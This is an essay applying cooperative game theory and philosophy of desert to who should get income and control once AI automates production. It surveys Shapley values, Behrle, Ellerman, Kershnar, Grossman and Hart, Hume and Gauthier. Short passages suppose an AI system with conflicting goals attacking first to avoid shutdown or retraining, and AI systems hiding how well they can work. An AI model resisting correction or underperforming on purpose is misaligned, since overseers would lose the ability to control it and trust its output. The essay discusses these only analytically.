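Shapley counted each worker separately in a model with one landlord, who owns a cornfield, and many landless peasants. He drew a curve showing how the crop grows with the number of peasants working. The landlord's share is proportional to the area under the curve, and the peasants' share to the area above it, up to the height of the full crop. If a few peasants can bring in most of the crop, the curve rises steeply and then flattens, so the landlord's share is large.

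Suppose labor consists of 100 workers, who can each make 0.2 alone, and that n workers on the owner's machines make 10√n. Fifty workers on the machines make about 71, and all 100 make 100, as before. Labor's combined Shapley value is about 43.5 instead of 60. The owner loses 100 if all the workers leave, but only about 0.5 if one leaves. The owner would rather lose any single worker than pay her more than that, so the core allows the 100 workers at most about 50 in total, instead of 100.

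The difference can be much larger when there are more workers than jobs. Shapley also studied a market in which some people have a left glove and others a right one, and only a pair has any value, which is one dollar. With one left glove and eight right ones, each owner of a right glove has a value of about 1.4 cents, so the eight together get about 11 cents. If they acted as one party, they would get 50 cents. Under perfect competition they would get nothing. Shapley notes that people on the crowded side of such a market can gain the advantage by keeping some of their members out of it.

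After automation, organizing hardly helps workers. Each of the hundred workers adds 0.2 if she joins before the owner and 0.3 if she joins afterwards, however many other workers have already joined. Each worker's Shapley value is therefore 0.25, or 25 in total, and the core still allows labor 20 to 30. The curve on Shapley's diagram is now almost flat, rising from 1,000 to 1,030. Supplementary workers might still raise their pay by acting together, but only up to the same ceiling as before.

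Whether one person or many people own the machines also makes little difference. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV* (Aumann and Shapley, 1970) studies games with so many participants that each is negligible. Under suitable conditions, one of which amounts to constant returns to scale, the core contains only the Shapley value. In market economies, this is also the competitive outcome. If many small owners competed for workers, labor would therefore get the full 30 that it adds, or 2.9 percent of the total instead of 2.4, because no single owner could hold out for part of it.

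### What people achieve only together

Before automation, the owner's output falls by 100 if all hundred workers leave together, but the losses from each worker leaving alone add up to only 50. Behrle bases his objection to marginal product on this kind of gap. In his story of the magical house, the workers' 109 bushels become 10,900, but nobody's marginal contribution includes any of the building work.

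Behrle starts from the premise, which Mulligan also accepts, that a person can deserve something on the basis of a fact only to the extent that the fact is about that person. He argues that the size of a worker's marginal contribution is mostly about other people. A television is worth nothing as a television without electricity, shops, a way to take payments and programs to watch. If any of the groups that provide these things stopped working, the person who builds televisions would contribute nothing. If ten such groups are each necessary for her contribution, she is only one of eleven parties with an equally good claim to credit for it.

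A defender of marginal product could reply that although the builder loses some credit for her own output, she gains some for making other people more productive. Behrle answers that individuals rarely make others much more productive. If all road workers quit, the loss would be disastrous and much larger than the sum of the losses if each quit separately. A large part of output is therefore left over after every individual has received credit for helping others. Behrle compares this remainder to manna from heaven and argues that nobody can object to sharing it equally by claiming to have contributed more.

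Behrle illustrates the argument in *You Didn't Earn That* with two simple economies. In the first, a worker can produce everything, but only with a second worker's help, and payment by marginal product divides the output equally between them. In the second, the worker depends on a whole group whose members each make little difference alone, and she gets almost everything. Behrle thinks real economies resemble the second. Without lithium there would be no batteries and no work for Apple's product managers, but employers pay lithium miners one by one.

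Behrle estimates that about half the credit for each person's wheat belongs to the builders of the house as a group. If they share that half equally, the most productive worker gets about 555 bushels and the others about 105 each, instead of 1,000 and 100. Some philosophers would go further and divide all the gains from cooperation equally, which would give the most productive worker 118 bushels and the others 109 each.

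Behrle doesn't work out the Shapley value for the house, but we can if we also assume that any 50 of the 100 workers can bring enough mud and thatch to build it. Whoever arrives fiftieth gets credit for completing the house, and each worker is equally likely to arrive fiftieth. The most productive worker's Shapley value is about 563 bushels, and each other worker's is about 104. These values are very close to Behrle's own estimate, so his objection to marginal product doesn't automatically count against the Shapley value.

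Behrle also objects to using the Shapley value for a whole economy. Calculating it requires knowing what an analyst at an investment bank would contribute as the first person in the economy, or the thousandth. Her job couldn't exist in an economy that small, so Behrle thinks the question makes no sense. This is a strong objection to any exact division among specialized workers, but a much weaker defense of labor's share after automation. The doubtful number there is what labor could make without machines, which is 20 in the example. Labor would get 15 if that number were 0 and 30 if it were 30, and its share would be under 3 percent in both cases.

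According to Behrle, the economist Amartya Sen objected in the 1980s that marginal product doesn't show who "actually" produced what. If a furniture workshop makes one chair fewer when a certain worker is away, it doesn't follow that she built any particular chair. Behrle agrees but thinks this doesn't refute the defender's claim. The missing chair can still measure how important she was as one cause of the workshop's output, even if many people worked on every chair. He adds that philosophers have since proposed several ways to measure the importance of one cause among many.

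Behrle's answer rebuts Sen's claim that joint contributions can't be separated. But we can know how important a cause was without knowing whether it deserves a reward. The green fertilizer, for example, has a measurable effect but doesn't deserve a reward.

### When machines need no human cooperation

Behrle's argument depends on people needing one another. Television builders need truckers and power workers today, but if machines can drive trucks and run power plants, no group of people is essential to anyone's output. In the example, all hundred workers together add 30 to what the owner makes, which is exactly the sum of the 0.3 that each adds alone. So in current production, workers achieve nothing together that their marginal products leave out.

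The same change weakens Sen's objection. When people and machines can each do the whole job, it is often clear which chairs a person made. Where they still share the work on each chair, Sen can deny that marginal product shows who made it. But giving credit according to the work each did doesn't help people much, because machines do nearly all of it.

Part of Behrle's objection survives. He gives the builders of the magical house credit for the wheat it multiplies, even though nobody has to cooperate to keep it working once it is standing. If many people together made the first machines possible, his reasoning would credit them with what those machines produce, even if they now add almost nothing. That claim would rest on past work, so it would weaken over time, because Behrle holds that the dead have no claim to current output, and later generations wouldn't have built anything.

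The machine owner would still need other people to cooperate in one way, by leaving the machines alone. Since v(S) is what a group can get whatever the others do, the figure of 1,000 assumes that they will. Shapley warns that such figures are too pessimistic if they count on threats that would badly harm the people making them. If workers could wreck the machines, but only by doing themselves great harm, the right figure for the owner would be somewhere between 1,000 and what would be left after an attack.

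Behrle doubts that people could claim a share of output because they obey the law and respect the owner's property. He points out that social institutions enable everything anyone does, but we still hold individuals responsible for what they do. He also imagines castaways on an island who agree to follow certain rules and then produce different amounts. The rules helped all of them, so he doesn't see why the rules would entitle those who produced less to more. Workers could answer that property rules protect the owner's 1,000 and very little of their own. In Behrle's view, they would have to show that the rules are unfair, not just that they benefit some people more.

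### Mixing in some equality

Another way to give labor more is to drop the requirement that people who add nothing get nothing. The Polish survey *The Shapley Value* includes egalitarian values among the extensions of Shapley's rule. A simple version splits half the total according to the Shapley value and the other half equally.

Before automation, this would give labor 55 of the 100, which is slightly less than its Shapley value and well within the core. After automation, labor would get half of 25 plus half of 515, or 270. The owner would get 760 but could make 1,000 alone, so it would do better by leaving. With 100 times the machines, labor would get 25,020, and the owner would give up almost 25,000 by staying.

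The core allows very little equal division. When the owner makes 1,000 alone, labor's share stays at or below 30 only if equal division covers no more than about 1 percent of the total. When the owner makes 100,000 alone, the limit is about 0.01 percent. A more generous division would have to be enforced, for example through taxes.

The owner's ability to leave shows that the owner wouldn't agree to the division voluntarily, not that a labor share of 270 is unfair. A more serious difficulty for the mixed rule is deciding who counts as a party. If the equal half is split among the hundred workers and the owner as 101 individuals, labor gets about 522 instead of 270. The number of workers hardly mattered under the Shapley value alone, but here it nearly doubles labor's amount. Equal division also ignores what anyone adds, so almost all of the 270 comes from treating the parties as equals.

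### Dividing votes instead of income

Shapley assumed that participants can transfer something like money among themselves in any amount, but control is harder to divide. Suppose each party received votes over the machines in proportion to its Shapley value, and a simple majority made every decision. After automation, labor would have 25 of the 1,030 votes and could never change the result.

Game theorists also use the Shapley value to measure voting power, by treating a group as worth 1 if it can win a vote and 0 if it can't. After automation, labor's 25 votes never turn a losing group into a winning one, so labor has no voting power, though it still receives 2.4 percent of the income. Before automation, a united labor party would have 60 votes out of 100 and all the power. A hundred separate workers would have about 43.5 votes between them, and the owner would have all the power.

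With three parties, the core may contain no division. In an example from Serrano, any two of three parties can form a majority and take the whole prize. If they agree to a third each, two of them can drop the other and take half each. The excluded party can then offer one of the two a little more than half to switch sides. Some pair can always do better than the proposed division, so if three companies controlled AI on these terms, the core would contain no division of that control.

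## Does contribution give AI's builders and owners a claim to control it?

The standard rules gave the machine owner nearly all of the 1,030, but only if we assume that she contributes whatever her machines make. The engineers who build an AI system also have a different claim from that of the shareholders who own the company, and both groups may want the power to direct the system as well as the income from it.

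### Owning a machine and producing with it

A machine can be productive while its owner does nothing. In *An Essay on Marxian Economics* (1942), the economist Joan Robinson stressed that "owning capital is not a productive activity". She thought it mattered little whether we call capital itself productive or say that it makes labor productive. Economists could blur the distinction between productive capital and a productive owner as long as the typical owner also ran the business. By her time, she wrote, most owners were shareholders who left that work to salaried managers.

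In *Desert and Capitalism Again*, the commentator Matt Bruenig gives examples of people who draw income from capital without doing any work. The owner of a blind trust doesn't know what the fund manager has bought. An owner in a coma still collects dividends, and so does a dead owner's estate. If Carl fell into a coma after setting up his gardening robot, the robot would still bring in the harvest, but it would be strange to say that Carl had grown it.

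An early investor in an AI company contributed something, since she chose to fund it and her money bought chips. But a person who later buys her shares pays her, not the company, so that payment buys no chips. The shares still carry the same dividends and votes, so contribution can't explain why the new owner should have those votes.

In *The Principle of Merit and the capital-labour split*, Jeppe von Platz (2021) presents a dilemma for people who defend capitalism as rewarding contribution. An idealized market does divide income between capital and labor according to one kind of contribution, but that kind is not a plausible measure of merit. Markets don't reward the kind of contribution that is.

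Suppose one person owns $1,000 of shares in an AI company and another owns $100,000, and neither does any work for it. If contribution means what their capital adds, the second person contributes a hundred times as much and the market pays her a hundred times as much, but she has done no more than the first to deserve it. If contribution means what they did, they contributed equally, and the market divides the returns wrongly. If each share carries one vote, the same dilemma applies to control.

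Stephen Kershnar (2005), in *Giving Capitalists Their Due*, offers the owners a defense. He defines a capitalist as someone who owns the assets of a business and organizes production, even if she does so through managers whose decisions she approves at some level. When she finds a cheaper way to make something, buyers get more for their money, and Kershnar thinks her profit roughly tracks how much better off they are. He concludes that she deserves the profit for her contribution to general welfare and, by the same reasoning, deserves her losses.

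Kershnar doesn't rely on the risks that investors take, because people who play the lottery also take large risks and seem to deserve little for it. Bruenig agrees, and imagines two people who buy equally risky assets while a third keeps the same amount of money under a mattress. One investor gains 1,000 dollars and the other loses 100. If taking risks made them deserving, the two investors should have received the same amount and done better than the third person.

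Kershnar's defense applies to a founder who saw a use for AI that nobody else had seen, but not to the owner of a blind trust, who approves nothing because she doesn't know what she owns. Even for the founder, the defense has three gaps.

Kershnar's argument depends on his assumption that existing property rights are permissible. He compares two people who take idle cars and give them to poor families, one by lawfully repossessing the cars and the other by stealing them. He thinks the thief probably deserves no reward, although the families benefit equally. Many writers deny that AI developers had any right to train on their work. On Kershnar's view, we would have to settle that dispute before we could say what the developers deserve.

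Kershnar also holds that an outcome is better when people get what they deserve, but he leaves open whether anyone has a duty to bring that outcome about. He finds it fitting that a person who creates economic value for others should receive economic value in return. That is a reason to pay her, but it can't easily become a reason to give her control, because Kershnar counts control over production as the capitalist's central function. She contributes by exercising control she already has, so her contribution can't be what entitled her to it.

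### Who is responsible for the product

The economist and philosopher David Ellerman, in *Reframing the Labor Question*, rejects the idea that machines and workers each earn a share of the product. He starts from a principle courts use: people should be legally responsible for what they deliberately did. A getaway car helps a robbery succeed, but only the driver stands trial, and being hired is no defense.

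Ellerman applies this principle to production. If a company uses capital K and labor L to make output Q, its "whole product" is (Q, −K, −L), which is everything it makes together with everything it uses up. Under current law, one party pays for all the inputs and owns all the output, while everyone else has only a claim to payment. Ellerman thinks that party should be the people who work in the enterprise, because they are jointly responsible for making the output and using up the inputs. They would still owe a machine's owner for its use, but the owner would have no claim to what they made with it.

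He points out that even now, owning machines doesn't mean owning what they produce. If the carmaker Studebaker had leased a factory to another company, that company would have owned the cars made there. Similarly, a cloud company that rents chips to an AI developer doesn't own the model the developer trains on them.

Full automation would make Ellerman's principle much less egalitarian. Suppose ten people direct AI systems that make everything a company sells. If the systems are tools, those ten are responsible for the whole product and, under the principle, should own all of it. Idle shareholders would have no claim, but neither would almost anyone else.

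Ellerman also argues that the employment contract is invalid because it is a contract to rent people. A truck's owner can hand over its use completely, he says, but a worker can't hand over her responsibility for what she does. This objection wouldn't apply to a company with no workers unless its AI systems were themselves responsible agents.

### What difference one developer makes

Builders have a better claim than idle owners because they did the work, but the size of their contribution depends on who else would have done it. Kershnar gives the example of a baseball player who is worth more to his team if his backup is bad. The backup's weakness affects how much difference the player makes, even though it isn't a benefit he provides.

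Suppose an AI system yields benefits of 1,200 a year for 20 years, or 24,000 in total. If a rival would have built the same system six months later, the first developer's marginal contribution is half a year of benefits, or 600.

| Time until a rival would have built it | Developer's marginal contribution | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100 | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 600 | 2.5% |
| 2 years | 2,400 | 10% |
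| Never | 24,000 | 100% |

A short lead is worth more if the benefits grow quickly. Suppose they double every year, and without the first developer, the first advance and all later progress would have come six months later. At any point after the first few years, the world's total benefit so far would have been about 29 percent smaller. But if the rival would soon have caught up to the technology's current level, the loss is again only a few months of early benefits.

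Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems, give a rough idea of how long a rival would have taken, though no public data show this directly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a score of about 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, dated November 18, 2025. Forecasting AI Futures' blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives a score of about 153, read from a graph by Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026. If the two scores are comparable, Anthropic came within about a point of Google's model 11 weeks later.

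That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI gives a range of 151.5 to 158.4 for the Google model. Anthropic put the trend before its newest models at about 15.5 points a year, so the range covers more than five months of progress. The data therefore can't distinguish a lead of 11 weeks from no lead.

Leads can also open suddenly. The blog post puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 161 in April 2026, 8 points above its model from two months earlier. At the older rate of progress, 8 points would have taken about six months. Both models are Anthropic's, so the comparison doesn't show how far rivals trailed the company. But it suggests that a developer can make a jump as large as the assumed six-month lead.

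Even exact release dates wouldn't show how much difference a developer makes. Rivals learn from a leader's products, so without the leader they might have taken much longer to reach the same point than the gap between release dates suggests. But marginal contribution is calculated by assuming that everyone else adjusts as well as possible. If the leader had never existed, its researchers and chips might have gone to its rivals, who would then have moved faster.

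A developer might object to being judged by what rivals would have done. Someone who pulls a child from a pond deserves thanks even if another bystander was about to jump in. Behrle notes that philosophers call this problem preemption, in which one cause makes no difference only because it stops another from producing the same effect. He also points out that the usual definition of a worker's marginal product assumes the worker is not replaced. A developer could ask for the same treatment and count everything its system does as its contribution.

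But workers could then make the same request. In Restrepo's economy, a delivery worker is worth only the compute she frees for other uses, because a machine could have done her job. If we ignore the developer's possible replacements, we should ignore hers too and give her credit for every delivery she makes. Her share would still be small if machines made most of the deliveries, but it would no longer depend on how much compute a machine would need to replace her.

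The Shapley value gives a rival credit for having been able to build the system, even if the rival built nothing that anyone needed. When the first developer and its rival are the only parties, the first developer gets 12,300 and the rival gets 11,700.

The developers get much less in the core if they also need something from the public, such as data, land or permission to operate. Suppose neither developer can produce the benefits without the public's cooperation, and the public can produce none without a developer. The public and the rival could still produce 23,400 without the first developer, so in the core the first developer gets at most 600, the rival gets nothing, and the public gets at least 23,400. This depends on the two developers competing. If they acted as one party, they could get any amount up to 24,000 in the core.

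Being the only one who can supply a necessary input doesn't settle who should have control either. When two inputs are both necessary, Behrle accepts that each contributes the whole output. If only one company can design the chips and only another can train the model, then on this view each has contributed everything the model produces. The two companies could divide the income, but they couldn't both have complete control of the model.

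Developers could instead claim credit as a group, since there would be no AI if none of them had done their work. But the builders of Behrle's magical house get credit by the same reasoning, and it applies equally to the writers whose work the models learned from. Such a group claim supports sharing control widely and gives no single company a special right to it.

### When AI does the building

Developers' own work is becoming easier to automate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes ways to track how much of the company's research and development AI performs. The company estimates that Claude led 26 percent of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than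 90 percent of the work, but it did none of the measured work entirely alone.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic reached these figures. The company gathered about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale proposed by Epoch AI.

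This method can cover far more work than a survey of employees. But two Claude models may misjudge what counts as leading a task in the same way, so the second might not catch the first one's mistakes. The result also covers only one company, which chose the measure and published the number. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, looked at the speed of Anthropic's progress instead of counting tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's 11-week investigation, which included interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the increase to AI assistance. The speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and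 fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

We can turn these estimates into marginal contributions. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI's marginal contribution is then 0.8 out of 2, or 40 percent. If the pace has risen only to 1.4, and AI again accounts for 80 percent of the increase, its marginal contribution is about 23 percent. People's marginal contribution is still close to 100 percent, because without them the work would largely stop. As with the fertilizers, the two contributions add up to more than 100 percent.

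Readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

AI systems still fall short on some everyday work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of the models met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

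This is compatible with Anthropic's estimate, since Claude can lead a task under supervision without meeting the standard for an employee. The kind of work also matters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. An AI system could lead a quarter of the work, much of it engineering, while people still supplied most of the new ideas. Anthropic also reports that AI systems' scores on one benchmark for reproducing results rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly perfect 15 months later, but reproducing a known result doesn't require a new idea.

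Someone can do most of the tasks in a project without making most of the contribution. Kershnar imagines a master and an apprentice who create a great work of art. The apprentice makes most of the brushstrokes, but Kershnar thinks the master deserves more because the vision was hers. If researchers still provide the vision, 26 percent overstates how much of their contribution AI has taken over. This argument would fail if AI systems also began to choose the research questions.

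Full automation couldn't undo what builders have already contributed, but their share of the credit for later systems depends on how we assign it. Suppose Fay designs an AI system, which designs its successor, and so on up to a tenth system. If we credit her with everything that wouldn't exist without her, she gets credit for all that the tenth system makes. If half the credit for each system's output goes to its designer, half of that to the designer's designer, and so on, she gets 1/1,024 of the credit for the tenth system's output. And if a rival would have started the same series six months later, she gets credit only for starting it six months sooner.

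A past contribution doesn't obviously justify indefinite control. A patent, for example, usually gives an inventor control of an invention for 20 years, after which anyone may use it. A builder who wants to keep control beyond such a period has to point to something she still does. She might say that she supervises the AI systems, but others could do that if they had control, so we would still need a reason to choose her.

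### Could the credit belong to AI systems?

If AI systems did nearly all research and production, a literal reading of the contribution principle would give them nearly all the shares. An owner could reply that the systems are only tools. Ellerman's principle would then give the credit to whoever uses the tools, and an owner who leaves the systems to run themselves isn't using them.

The case for crediting AI systems rests on consistency. We praise a researcher for a new training method because she understood the problem, compared possible solutions and chose a good one. If an AI system did the same, it would be arbitrary to deny it credit because it runs on chips. Ellerman's objection to renting people, that workers can't transfer responsibility for their choices to an employer, might also apply. If the system were really responsible for its choices, its developer couldn't transfer that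 responsibility to a customer.

Kershnar holds that a being that produces something valuable deserves a reward only if it is morally responsible for what it did and the reward would be good for it. Clark's view that only sentient beings have claims resembles the second requirement. An owner in a coma can benefit from money but did nothing to earn this year's income. An AI system might do the work but fail the second requirement because it has no well-being for a reward to improve. High output doesn't show that an AI system meets either requirement, and whether any does is unsettled.

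It is also unclear who would hold the claim. A developer can run a million copies of a model. Each copy adds very little if it counts as a separate party, because another copy could take its place, but the model may add almost everything if it counts as a single party. Giving each copy a vote would be worse, since anyone with enough compute could create a majority. A developer could also train a model to give its share back, which would leave the developer in control in practice.

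The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a different argument for AI rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for certain harms. Their argument concerns capable systems whose goals conflict with people's. People would have reason to switch off or retrain such a system, and it would have reason to attack first, although both sides would be better off at peace. Contracts would let both sides gain from many small trades, and the side that attacked would lose those gains.

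This argument doesn't require AI systems to be conscious or to deserve anything. It also doesn't support giving them control in proportion to what they produce, because trade requires only enough rights to make deals worth keeping. But property can bring control. An AI system that owned its compute could decide what to run on it, so Salib and Goldstein's proposal would need limits if people were to keep that power. The peace they describe also depends on people continuing to have something the systems want.

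### Why control and not just payment?

Builders could receive generous pay without keeping control, so to justify control they need to show that pay isn't enough. Economists have made a similar argument for the ownership of companies.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out the theory in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). No contract can cover everything that might happen, so someone has to decide what it leaves open. Grossman and Hart define ownership of an asset as the right to make those decisions. Ownership matters because people often have to invest time or money before they know how they will divide the gains. If a contract can't describe the investment, it can't guarantee payment for it, and a person without control of the asset may get too little in later bargaining to make the investment worthwhile.

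Suppose a developer and a hospital are working on an AI system for diagnosis. The developer could make an improvement worth 60 with effort that costs her 40. They can't describe the improvement in advance, so they will bargain over the 60 afterwards and split equally whatever they gain by agreeing. If the hospital controls the system, the developer can't use the improvement elsewhere and gets 30. That is less than her cost, so she doesn't make the improvement.

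If the developer controls the system, she can sell the improved version to someone else for an extra 50. An agreement with the hospital adds only 10, and she gets half of that, so she receives 55. She now makes the improvement, for a total net gain of 60 − 40 = 20.

But the hospital might also be able to contribute by reorganizing its records, which would cost 40 and make the system worth 70 more. Without control, it would get only 35 of that, so it wouldn't reorganize them. If it had control and could get most of the 70 without the developer, it would, for a net gain of 30. If only one of them can have control, it should be the hospital, because the investment that its control makes possible is worth more.

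Control should therefore go to whoever makes the most important investment that a contract can't secure. This is a better argument for builders' control than desert is, because it explains why money alone may not be enough. But it justifies control by what people will do if they have it, so once a developer has built a system, her past effort is no further reason to leave her in charge. The exception is that other people may not invest now if they expect to lose control later.

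If AI systems can make both improvements, and anyone can buy the compute to run them at a known price, neither the developer nor the hospital has to make an effort that a contract can't describe. The system then gets its improvements whoever controls it, so transferring control between them changes who gets the income but not how much the system produces. If no human investment mattered anywhere in the economy, Grossman and Hart's theory would give no reason to prefer giving control to builders, investors or anyone else. A society could divide control by some other principle, such as equal citizenship, without weakening anyone's incentive to improve AI.

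The theory wouldn't show that equal control was best. Grossman and Hart assume that the parties can bargain without waste once they have invested, but millions of people sharing control might find it hard to agree. In their model, the two parties also bear the consequences of their own decisions, but AI systems can harm people who took no part in the bargain and who have an interest in control even if they invest nothing.

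Contracts might also fail to secure AI systems' effort, for example if the systems could hide how well they are able to work. The theory would then favor giving them some control through ownership, unless developers could reliably train them to want to work well without that incentive.

Some human effort may also remain hard to put into a contract, especially checking that AI systems are safe. A company can count the hours its staff spend on tests, but it can't easily specify how carefully they should look for problems nobody has thought of. If safety checking became the most important human investment, Grossman and Hart's reasoning would favor giving control to the people who do it, who may be neither the builders nor the owners.

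## What have philosophers said about people who cannot contribute?

Unlike builders, investors and safety testers, many people can't point to anything they did for AI, and under full automation most of them would have no way to start contributing. Philosophers were arguing about those who contribute little or nothing long before AI. They had in mind animals, conquered peoples, infants and people with severe disabilities, and several used versions of the same reductio against theories of justice that leave these groups with nothing.

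### Creatures too weak to resist

In *Of Justice*, part of his 1751 book on morals, Hume imagines a species that lives among us and can reason, but is too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They couldn't own anything, because they would have to give up whatever we wanted.

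Hume reaches this conclusion because he thinks rules of justice and property exist only where they are useful. If nature gave everyone more goods than they could want, nobody would divide those goods up, just as nobody divides up the air. If everyone cared about strangers as much as themselves, nobody would need promises. In a famine that no amount of work could relieve, people would take what they needed to survive. If one group could mistreat another without suffering for it, the stronger group would gain nothing from rules that restrained it.

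In this passage, Hume makes justice depend on power rather than contribution, so his case is closer to the worry about leverage than to the argument about contribution. His creatures obey orders and might do all the farming, but he would still deny them a right to the harvest. People who produced nothing could have that right if they could cause enough trouble. In the garden, Beth's claim against Carl would depend less on her 30 kilograms of vegetables than on whether she could unplug the robot.

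Hume opposed distributing property by merit. He thought merit was so uncertain, and people rated their own so highly, that any society that tried it would collapse. He did want people to keep what they produce, because this encourages them to work. That reason is much weaker when machines do the work.

Scholars disagree about whether Hume was permitting the strong to act this way or only predicting that they would. Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), suggests a charitable reading, on which the weak can't count on rules that the strong made for their own benefit. She adds that children don't make the rules either, but can still have rights under them. She thinks Hume was really writing about men's power over women. Hume says that women can usually break up the alliance of men against them. He also says that Europeans were "tempted" to imagine themselves far above the American Indians,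 which suggests that he thought they were wrong. But he also writes that we "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice" toward the creatures, and the charitable reading has trouble explaining this statement about what we owe them.

Philosophers also disagree about who the creatures could be. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) describes several answers. Simon Hope points to the word "species" and argues that the creatures can only be animals, because human beings depend on one another too much to ever be so unequal. Brian Barry replies, in effect, that humanity could be the weaker side if it met a species with far better technology. Hope's reading is reassuring only as long as people depend on one another, and full automation would remove much of that dependence.

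Hume's creatures still have the protection of human kindness, but Zagorac argues that this isn't enough. People can feel for everyone, but they mostly help those close to them. Kindness has no fixed minimum, and the strong tend to stop being kind when their interests conflict with those of the weak. Relying on kindness also lets the strong decide what is good for the weak. Zagorac illustrates this with an example from Michael Ridge, in which the crew of an advanced spaceship finds a planet facing ecological disaster. The inhabitants refuse to leave, so the crew moves them by force, convinced that this is for the best. Similarly, the owners of AI could give everyone a generous income out of kindness and still decide where people live and what they may do.

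Abundance would solve only part of the problem. Hume thought justice would be pointless if everyone had more than enough, but he was imagining a world in which anyone who had something taken could easily get another just as good. Machines might make food that plentiful, but land and control would still be scarce. If Carl has the final say over what the robot plants, Anne can't get an equivalent elsewhere.

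### Justice as a bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier turned a similar idea into a detailed mutual-advantage theory, in which justice consists of terms that each party gains from accepting, given what each brings. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he starts from the fact that people who each pursue their own interest often end up worse off than if they had all held back. He concludes that it can be rational to accept moral limits on self-interest. Moore explains in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality* that Gauthier wants to derive justice from the choices of people who take no interest in one another's well-being, so that even a selfish person would have a reason to be just.

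Gauthier's bargainers know who they are and what they can do. They divide the cooperative surplus, which is whatever they can produce together beyond what they would have without an agreement. Each first claims as much of it as possible while leaving the others no worse off than they started, and then each gives something up. Gauthier measures a person's relative concession as

(claim − outcome) / (claim − starting point)

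and argues that rational bargainers would choose the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

In the earlier example of labor and the machine owner, this rule gives the same amounts as the Shapley value. Before automation, labor can claim up to 100 and the owner up to 80. If labor gets 60 and the owner 40, each concedes half of what it could have gained by cooperating. After automation, they make 1,030 together, but only 10 of that is surplus. Labor gets half the surplus, which brings its total to 25.

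The outcome of a bargain depends heavily on where each side starts, and Gauthier doesn't let people improve their starting point by force. He imagines masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides would gain, because the masters would no longer have to coerce the slaves and the slaves would no longer be beaten. But once free, the former slaves would have no reason to keep serving, since only the earlier violence made the terms look acceptable. Gauthier therefore requires that nobody enter the bargain with gains made by worsening someone else's position, except where that was necessary to avoid a loss. A person's position counts as worsened if they are worse off than they would have been in the other person's absence.

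This rule forbids plunder but doesn't require help. Gauthier accepts that a rich man may feast while a poor woman starves at his gate, and that she may not take even the crumbs if he would rather feed them to his birds. He also writes that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

Gauthier's contract excludes people who cannot contribute because self-interested bargainers gain nothing by including them. Eggers, in *Applied ethics: A challenge to contractarianism*, points out that their inability to sign a contract can't be the reason, because nobody signs Gauthier's. It is a hypothetical agreement, and we could ask what terms an infant would have accepted.

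Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, applies this to automation, arguing that AI able to work on its own would remove the incentives to cooperate that human labor used to supply. That is a little too strong if compute stays scarce, because Gauthier's bargain would still include people, though only over that surplus of 10. It would exclude them if the owner lost more by dealing with them than the 5 she gains from it.

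### Does a person have to earn a claim to justice?

Allen Buchanan's *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990) rejects Gauthier's view that a person has a claim to share in what society produces only if she can contribute to it or harm those who do. Buchanan thinks her claims should depend on facts about her, such as what she needs and whether she can suffer or make choices, rather than on how useful or dangerous she is to others. On his view, a child with a fatal illness and a healthy child have the same basic claim to decent treatment, although only the healthy child will ever contribute anything in return.

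A follower of Gauthier could reply that Buchanan's objection misses Gauthier's aim, which was to show that even a selfish person has a reason to be just. A child's needs give a selfish person no such reason. This reply has some force, but it defends the theory only as an account of what selfish people would agree to. Someone who uses the contribution principle to say who *ought* to control AI needs more than that, because keeping stolen money may be in a thief's interest and still be wrong.

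Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum developed the objection by examining disability. They mainly criticized John Rawls, whose theory of justice is far more egalitarian than Gauthier's. Rawls nonetheless began with citizens who can cooperate fully over a whole life, and postponed the question of people who never can.

In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay writes partly as the mother of Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities. She argues that picturing society as a bargain among independent adults leaves out dependent people and those who care for them. Everyone begins life dependent, and most people become dependent again. A woman who spends her days caring for someone who can't return the help has less time to look after her own interests. Kittay compares what society owes her to the work of a doula, who cares for a new mother so that the mother can care for her baby. The help is passed on rather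 than returned to the person who gave it, so adding up what each pair of people exchange would miss its purpose.

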